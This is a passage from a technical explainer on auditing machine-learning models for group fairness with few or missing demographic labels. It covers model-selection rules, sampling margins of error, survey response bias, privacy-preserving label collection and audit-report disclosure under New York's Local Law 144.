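| None | XRM, then group DRO | 83.1% |
| Selecting a model | CnC | 82.1% |
| Fitting and selecting on validation data | ProME | 87.0% |
| Training and selection | Group DRO | 83.4% |

XRM beats every method that uses true labels only for selection. The figures come from different research teams and test conditions, so a one-point gap means little, but they show that selection without labels can work when the minority consists of people or images for which a shortcut fails. Selection without labels is less promising for credit data. In the earlier lending example, most of the errors fell on the majority, so selection would favour models that served the majority better.

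### ProME's selection rule

ProME, which needs group labels only at this stage, selects a model in four steps:

1. Save the network at several points during training.
2. Freeze each saved network and replace its last layer.
3. Fit the new last layer on validation data with group labels, giving every group equal weight.
4. Pick the network and last layer with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation data.

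Refitting comes first because a network can contain the right information while its last layer uses it badly. Wang and colleagues compared four ways of training on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before refitting and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards, so the earlier scores were a poor guide to the final result. On CelebA, refitting a single saved network gave 86.9%, while choosing among several refitted networks gave 89.3% or 89.9%, depending on which ones the researchers had saved. However, steps 3 and 4 use the same data, so the rule can favour a network whose last layer has overfitted that data.

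Where the labels come from matters a great deal. Fitting the last layer of the same Waterbirds network gave 73.8% with labelled training images and 92.5% with labelled validation images. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the small number of waterbirds over land in the training set, but the validation set has few of them too, so memorisation of the training images probably plays a part. *NeuronTune* also cites memorisation to explain a similar drop, from 92.2% to 78.0%, when its method looked for shortcuts in the training data instead of the validation data. A lender that can afford a few hundred labels should therefore probably collect them from people outside its training set.

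Those labels may be more useful for choosing an ordinary model than for running a special training method. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tuned ordinary training carefully on seven image datasets and found that many fairness methods did not reliably beat it. They chose the ordinary model closest to an ideal point, where each group's accuracy is the highest that any candidate achieved for that group. If that point is 95% for the majority and 90% for the minority, a model with 92% and 88% is closer than one with 94% and 84%. The second model would have the higher average accuracy if the majority made up 80% of the data.

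### What a small labelled sample can show

Suppose an auditor has true labels for 200 members of a group, and the model is wrong about 20% of them. For an error rate e measured on n people, the 95% margin is

1.96 √(e(1 − e)/n) = 1.96 √(0.2 × 0.8/200) = 5.5 percentage points

The group's true error rate is therefore probably between 14.5% and 25.5%. If a second group of 200 has a similar error rate, the margin of error on the gap between the two rates is 7.8 points. Halving either margin takes four times as many people.

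Benchmarks have the same problem. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 84% has a margin of error of about 5 points. Evidential Alignment's 1.3-point lead over NeuronTune corresponds to two or three more photographs classified correctly.

Small samples also make it harder to choose between models. If two models have true error rates of 20% and 25% for the group, and their mistakes are independent, the worse model will look better in about 12% of samples of 200 members. With 20 members, this rises to about a third. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) reports experiments with 26,000 and 260 training examples. Tuning for the worst group worked well with the large sample, but with the small one it was unreliable and sometimes produced a higher worst-group loss than tuning for the overall loss. The paper recommends tuning for the overall loss when validation data are scarce.

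In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), one validation set had only two minority examples, so a model that is right half the time for that group has a 25% chance of a perfect score on it.

An auditor should not reuse the sample that the developer used to select the model. If 20 models all have a true error rate of 20% for a group, and their mistakes are independent, the one that scores best on a sample of 200 members will appear to have an error rate of about 15%. Using half of 400 labels for selection and the other half for the audit avoids this bias but widens the margin of error in both.

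Finding 200 members of a group that makes up 10% of customers takes about 2,000 answers from a random sample. An auditor can reduce this number by inviting more people whose names and addresses suggest membership, but must then weight each answer by the inverse of that person's chance of being invited. Without these weights, the results will count people from neighbourhoods where the group is concentrated too heavily.

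### Who agrees to answer

The margin of error is valid only if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Suppose a lender approved 700 of 1,000 applicants from group a and 500 of 1,000 from group b, and later asked them all for their race. If 30% of approved applicants and 10% of refused applicants answer, the lender hears from 240 members of a, of whom 210 were approved, and 200 members of b, of whom 150 were approved. The measured approval rates are 87.5% and 75%, a gap of 12.5 points when the true gap is 20.

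The lender can correct the error in this example because it knows what share of approved and refused applicants answered. Counting each approved respondent as 1/0.3 people and each refused one as 1/0.1 restores the true rates. The correction fails if response rates also differ between groups. For example, refused members of b might be especially reluctant to answer, and the lender cannot detect this because it does not know the race of people who did not answer.

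Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, consider self-reported labels the most accurate but also the most likely to be missing, because many people share sensitive details only if they have a strong enough incentive or support the purpose. Paying people to report would raise the response rate, but they warn that it could lead already exploited groups to give up more of their privacy than others. They also note that self-reported race may be the wrong measure if discrimination depends on how others perceive a person's race. In that case, an auditor could pay people to label a small sample by appearance.

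### Letting someone else hold the labels

People may be more willing to answer if the lender never sees their answers. A trusted third party can collect the labels, match them to the lender's decisions and return only group totals. With secure multiparty computation, even the third party does not need to see individual labels.

One simple version splits each person's label, which is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, into two numbers. The survey software picks a random number below 1,000, say 731, and sends it to the lender. For a member, it then sends the auditor 270, because 731 + 270 = 1,001, which leaves 1 after dropping the thousand. Neither number alone reveals anything about the label. To count the group's members among approved applicants, the lender and the auditor each add up their numbers for those applicants. They then add the two sums together and drop whole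 thousands, which gives the correct count as long as it is below 1,000.

The totals can still leak information. A lender that asks for the number of group members among 100 applicants, and then among 99 of them, learns whether the last person belongs to the group. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each total, so that one person's presence barely changes the chance of any result. At a strict setting (ε = 0.1, which limits that change to about 10%), the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 people. This shifts the measured error rate by about 7 percentage points for a group of 200, which is more than the sampling margin, but by only 0.7 points for a group of 2,000. Testing many candidate models requires many totals, and each one either reveals more information or requires more noise.

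Andrus and Villeneuve object that encryption protects people's identities but gives them no say in how an organisation classifies them or defines fairness. They favour data trusts, in which an independent trustee manages the data, and data cooperatives, in which members pool and jointly govern their data. Members could choose the categories and decide which audits to allow. Andrus and Villeneuve doubt that such bodies will form unless law or public pressure makes companies use them, but they report that Meta and Airbnb had begun to explore third-party arrangements by 2022.

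### What an audit report has to disclose

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, a published audit must compare selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. It must also state how many people's categories are unknown. The city's rules let auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data.

When labels are incomplete, a report also needs to state where the labels came from, who was more likely to lack a label, and whether the developer used the same people to choose the model and to audit it. It should list the candidate models and the rule for choosing among them. Without any labels, for instance, a method that weights people by group gives everyone the same weight, which makes it the same as ordinary training.

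Worst-group accuracy can depend heavily on how the groups are defined. On CivilComments, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* reports 81.8% for DFR, which refits the last layer on balanced data, while Wang and colleagues report 70.1%. The first paper's data table has 4 groups and the second paper uses 16, which probably explains much of the difference.

Suppose a lender announces that a new model has cut the gap in error rates between women and men from 6 points to 2. It has labels for 1,000 people, and a fuller report would include this table:

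| Group | People | Error rate, old model | Error rate, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 12% | 14% |
| Black men | 100 | 12% | 24% |
| White women | 400 | 18% | 16% |
| Black women | 100 | 18% | 26% |
| All men | 500 | 12% | 16% |
| All women | 500 | 18% | 18% |

The announcement is accurate, but the gap between men and women shrank only because the model got worse for men. It did no better for women as a whole, and its errors rose sharply for Black applicants of both sexes. Reporting only the gap would have hidden these changes.

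The report also needs to show how much error rates vary by chance. Suppose the lender retrains the old model several times with different random seeds, and its error rate ranges from 14% to 24% for Black women and from 10% to 15% for Black men. The new model's 26% error rate for Black women could then be partly due to chance, but its 24% for Black men is well outside the old model's range.

Disclosing that a sample is biased does not correct the bias. If the lender asked 5,000 people and the 1,000 people are those who answered, the report should include this, but a regulator still would not know how the model treats the other 4,000.
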